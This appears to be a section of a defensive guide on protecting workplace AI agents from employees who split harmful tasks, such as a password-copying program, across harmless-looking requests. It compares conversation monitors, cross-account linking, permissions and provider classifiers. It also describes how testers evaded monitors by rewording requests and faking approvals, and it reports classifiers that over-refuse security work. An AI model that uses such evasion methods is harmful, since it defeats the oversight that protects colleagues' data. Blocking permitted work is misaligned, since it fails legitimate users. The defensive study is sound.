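If thefts occur independently at an average of 1.8 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is $1-e^{-1.8}$, or 83%. Stopping 95% of the programs later would reduce this to 36%. A company that could not survive the $2 million case should limit that probability instead of relying on the expected loss, because an average can make rare disasters look manageable.

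### What extra attacker effort is worth

Roshan and Nagesh found that the security prompt made attackers work harder, but the estimate above does not lower the risk to account for this. Extra effort reduces risk only if some attackers give up or the company catches more of them.

Whether an attacker gives up depends on what they have to gain. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) argues that attackers have limited time and resources, so how easily they can find a working attack matters. An attacker needs ten messages on average if each has a 10% chance of success, and twenty if each has a 5% chance. Ten more messages might put off a curious employee, but probably not someone who wants the payroll password. An automated attacker can send them with almost no extra time or effort. In Franco's tests, an open-weight model produced the attacks without a human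 expert, and most successes came within one or two revisions.

Making an attacker send more messages can help the defender more when a monitor is also in place. If the monitor has a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each message, and the company can act before the theft, it would catch 26% of six-message attacks and 46% of twelve-message attacks. In the worked example, if this monitor is added to the other protections and the prompt doubles the length of an attack from six messages to twelve, about a quarter fewer thefts succeed than with six-message attacks under the same monitor.

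That calculation treats each message as an independent chance of detection, so it is probably too optimistic for the same reason as the formula for repeated attempts. A monitor that fails to flag the backup utility at the second message may also fail to flag it at the twelfth. If nobody reviews the conversations, the extra messages only delay the theft by a few minutes.

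## Adding protections outside the prompt

Roshan and Nagesh recommend "dynamic runtime state and intent analysis" but don't describe a design for it. State is a record of what has happened in a session, such as which files the agent has read and where it has sent data. Intent is what the user seems to want, judged from all the requests together. By the end of the conversation about the backup utility, the state would include a program that copies the folder with saved passwords from every computer in the department. The apparent intent would be to collect colleagues' passwords.

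### Reading the whole conversation

A filter that reads one message at a time sees only a request to add some folders to a program. A session monitor is a separate model that rereads the conversation as it grows and scores how suspicious it has become. It raises its first flag at message

$$t^* = \min\{t : f(m_1,\dots,m_t) \ge \theta\}$$

where $f$ is the suspicion score for all messages up to $t$, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users.

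Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the earlier messages help a monitor. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. In each attack, they marked a "harm window" from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. The table gives results for one small model, Gemma 4 26B, used as the monitor, with false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations.

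| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks flagged | First flag within the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the requests achieve together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Quotes that another model call picks from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User and tool messages only, with a prompt published in 2025 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

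The first two monitors both judge the agent's action and differ only in whether they are given the history. Including it cut missed attacks from about 22% to 6%. The 2025 prompt by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues also did well on these attacks but was useless against indirect prompt injection. A monitor that judges the agent's actions worked against both.

The low figures in the last column are less worrying than they look, because almost all the mistimed flags came too early. If the user is an attacker, stopping at a preparatory step does no harm. A late flag would be much worse, because the theft of passwords can't be undone.

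False alarms are a bigger problem. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are malicious, a monitor with these rates would flag nine or ten of them along with about 1,000 honest ones. A company can't block every flagged user, but it could have the agent ask whose files a program will copy, or send the most suspicious cases to a reviewer. Most versions of the action-based monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. These flags can be useful, since an attacker may try again after a refusal, but they add to the reviewer's work.

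These results come from simulated conversations about general agent tasks, and one model wrote all the agent's replies and tool outputs. The main tests did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Rereading the conversation after every message also takes a lot of computation. If every message has the same length, doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the text that the monitor processes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses that takes less computation. After each reply, the software prompts Claude for a short assessment of the conversation, including the type of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because Claude's processed version of the conversation is still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations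 that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so the assessment could catch a smaller share of real attacks. Like the risk ratings that OpenHands agents give their own actions, it may miss a disguised attack that fooled the agent, and it comes only after the reply. It therefore works better for finding users to investigate than for stopping a harmful program before the user sees it.

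### Linking conversations and accounts

If an attacker starts a new conversation for each part of a program, each session contains little for a monitor to detect. *Magnet* (2026) found that spreading a harmful task over separate sessions worked against some models but not others, and argues for monitoring each user or organisation instead of each session.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that also links different accounts. It handles each new request in four steps:

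1. An ordinary monitor scores the request and the conversation so far.
2. The system turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from any account.
3. If the score is high, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, the system gathers the most suspicious ones.
4. A second model reads them together and decides whether to allow the new request.

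Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no delay. Brown and colleagues split hacking tasks across accounts, hid them among honest conversations, and compared this linked monitor with an ordinary one. With ten times as many honest conversations as harmful ones, the linked monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of honest conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred times as many honest conversations, the linked monitor caught 66% at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% caught by the ordinary one.

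The honest traffic was mostly routine programming and web tasks, so the false-alarm rate for security staff and administrators would probably be higher.

Brown and colleagues also gave six testers two months and let them see all the monitor's scores. Changing names and vocabulary could scatter an attack across clusters, so the researchers revised the system to search several related clusters at once. Some testers faked approvals to mislead the second model, and the monitor missed 116 of those 644 sessions. A separate monitor therefore still has some of the prompt's weakness if it is a language model reading the attacker's text. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within a single conversation.

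Linking requests by similarity has a theoretical limit. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who use a fresh identity for each request and combine the answers elsewhere. The researchers prove that, for a fixed attack without retries, the best possible trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing honest requests depends entirely on how honest requests for the same capabilities are grouped. A useful defence is possible only if honest users are recognisable over time, rather than appearing as unconnected strangers like the attackers. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of honest requests for the same capabilities and 0.5% of other traffic.

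Staff sign in under their own names, so an employer, unlike a public service, can group an employee's conversations without guessing which accounts belong together. It still can't see requests that the employee sends to another provider.

### Permissions, credentials and approval

Permissions can block an action without anyone judging the user's intent, whereas monitors have to recognise an attack. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that decisions about which tools an agent may use and how agents delegate work can limit the effects of a weakness or amplify them.

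The most useful rule for direct attacks is that an agent should have no more access than the user it works for. If the company's assistant runs under a powerful shared account, an ordinary employee can use that account's access by asking for a department-wide backup. If it runs with the employee's own rights, it can't read colleagues' folders unless the employee already could. Narrow tools help in the same way. An agent that maintains a website needs a command to publish pages, but not one that runs programs on other computers.

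A separate service can hold passwords and access keys and perform a fixed set of operations for the agent. The agent can then publish a page, for example, without reading the key, so the user can't talk it into revealing the key. Keys that expire quickly limit the damage if one leaks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions, requires customers in one tier to stop using long-lived access keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

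Human approval protects against a malicious user only if someone other than that user gives it. For the backup utility, that could be the owners of the files or the IT manager. Review time depends on how often the agent asks for approval. If 200 developers each trigger five requests a day and each request takes a minute to check, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours a day, and reviewers with that workload will probably start approving requests without reading them. If only actions on other people's computers need approval, and these come up 20 times a day, reviewing takes 20 minutes a day.

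### Task-specific tools: CODE-KIT

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restricting an agent's tools works better than telling it to be careful. Its benchmark has 7,400 ordinary tasks, such as completing a function or deleting a file, and measures 11 kinds of mistake, including changing unrelated files, altering the system unnecessarily and failing the task.

The researchers' protection, CODE-KIT, combines written rules with five tools. Two trace how files depend on each other, and three make narrow edits, such as changing one function without touching the rest of the file. A separate model reads the task and gives the agent only the rules and tools it needs. The table shows the average rate over the 11 kinds of mistake for two open-source harnesses running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

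| Protection | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules only | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five tools at once | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% |

Written rules made almost no difference on average, while CODE-KIT cut mistakes by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. Giving the agent all five tools worked less well than CODE-KIT, because the agent sometimes chose the wrong one. In smolagents, the share of failed tasks rose from 32% to 53% with all five tools but fell to 24% with CODE-KIT. So tighter limits don't have to make an agent less useful, although the automated judge used to assess task success agreed with human reviewers only 72% of the time.

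CODE-KIT doesn't fully enforce its limits. In OpenHands, the agent could still change files through the ordinary editor or the command line, which remained available alongside the special tools. Do and colleagues conclude that permissions need to cover every tool.

CODE-KIT was not designed to handle malicious users or multi-turn attacks. Its model selects tools based on the user's description of the task, so an attacker could gain access to more powerful tools by describing a task that seems to need them. A company could adapt the idea by limiting the tools available to each employee's role and letting the model choose only from those.

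### Code that leaves the sandbox

A sandbox protects the operator's machine, but the employee can still copy the finished backup utility out and run it elsewhere. Blocking downloads would only slow this down, because users have to see the agent's code to do their work, and they can copy it from the screen.

The remaining defences are to stop the agent from writing the program, or to protect the computers where it would run. Colleagues' computers can block unapproved software and keep saved passwords encrypted. These protections also help if the employee got the program from another model or wrote it alone. Coding agents' sandboxes have failed, so an operator should keep valuable credentials out of them even when the settings look strict.

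### The provider's classifiers

A company that rents a model may also get protection from the provider. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, runs with separate AI systems that check for misuse in cybersecurity and some other areas. When these systems flag a request, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead and tells the user.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

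| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, attacks on passwords, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
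| Benign | Debugging, IT administration, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

The password copier belongs in the top row. The backup utility does the same thing but looks like IT administration. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, which a classifier can't determine from the request.

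There is strong evidence that these protections work against openly harmful requests. One outside tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defences, even when the tester added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test. But Trajectory Labs' split-up requests were within Anthropic's policy, so even a classifier that applied the policy perfectly would have let them through.

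Providers can also repair a classifier quickly for all their customers, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

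Fable 5's classifiers were already cautious. At launch they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could have been much higher for security staff. If 5% of all sessions concerned security, the classifiers could have interrupted almost all of those and still kept the average below 5%. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

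Many of these blocks may have been avoidable. Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

These classifiers only partly defend against the employee's theft, even when they trigger. They are mainly meant to withhold abilities that weaker models lack, and Opus 4.8 can easily write a program that copies folders. An operator who wants to stop such programs still needs its own monitor or permissions. A general-purpose input filter may not be enough either, since Llama Guard 3 did no better than a broad security prompt in Wu and colleagues' tests.

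### Action against accounts

An attacker whose request is blocked can send another, but restricting the account affects every later conversation. Anthropic restricts accounts and also checks applicants in advance, through a verification programme with three tiers of access. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their security work, and individuals can get only the lowest tier. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw their access.

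Detecting misuse over many requests requires storing conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, with few exceptions, and logs every time a person views it. Storing this traffic is a drawback for customers with confidential code. A company that monitors its own staff faces the same trade-off, and should tell them what it records and who can read it.

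The company can also respond in ways that a provider can't. After several suspicious conversations, it can ask the employee's manager about the supposed backup project, remove the agent's access to shared folders or start an investigation. A person should review the evidence first, because most flags will concern honest employees.

### Choosing what to add

The table matches each kind of attack to the protection most likely to help once a security prompt has failed.

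| Attack | Protection to add | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly malicious request | Input filter or provider's classifier | Interrupts honest security work | Strong for single messages |
| Harmful goal spread over one conversation | Monitor that reads the whole conversation | Extra computing, many false alarms | 93–96% of split-up tasks flagged, compared with 78% for a one-message monitor |
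| Parts requested in several conversations or accounts | Monitor that links them, followed by action against accounts | Stored conversations, less privacy | 81–87% of attacks caught in light traffic, fewer in heavy traffic |
| Disguised request with no sign of harm | Access based on the user's role, and a check of the stated purpose with someone else | Delays for honest users | Little direct measurement |
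| Harmful command that the agent runs | Narrow permissions, sandbox, credentials out of reach, approval by someone else | Setup work, slower tasks | Works regardless of intent if it covers every tool |
| Harmful program that the user runs elsewhere | Monitor on the agent's output, and protection of the target computers and data | Restrictions on staff computers | A sandbox around the agent does not help |

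A prompt alone is enough if the company can accept the consequences of an attacker getting past it. To check this, the company can set the attack success rate in its loss estimate to 100%, since a persistent employee may eventually find a wording that works. The loss will usually be acceptable if the agent has no access that the user doesn't already have, and if any harmful code it might write is easy to get elsewhere.

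An assistant that edits a public website with the employee's own permissions might pass this test, but one that can run programs on every computer in the department fails it, however well its prompt scores. The company should reduce the second assistant's access first, because this works even when nobody recognises the attack, and then add a monitor for the harm that the remaining access allows.
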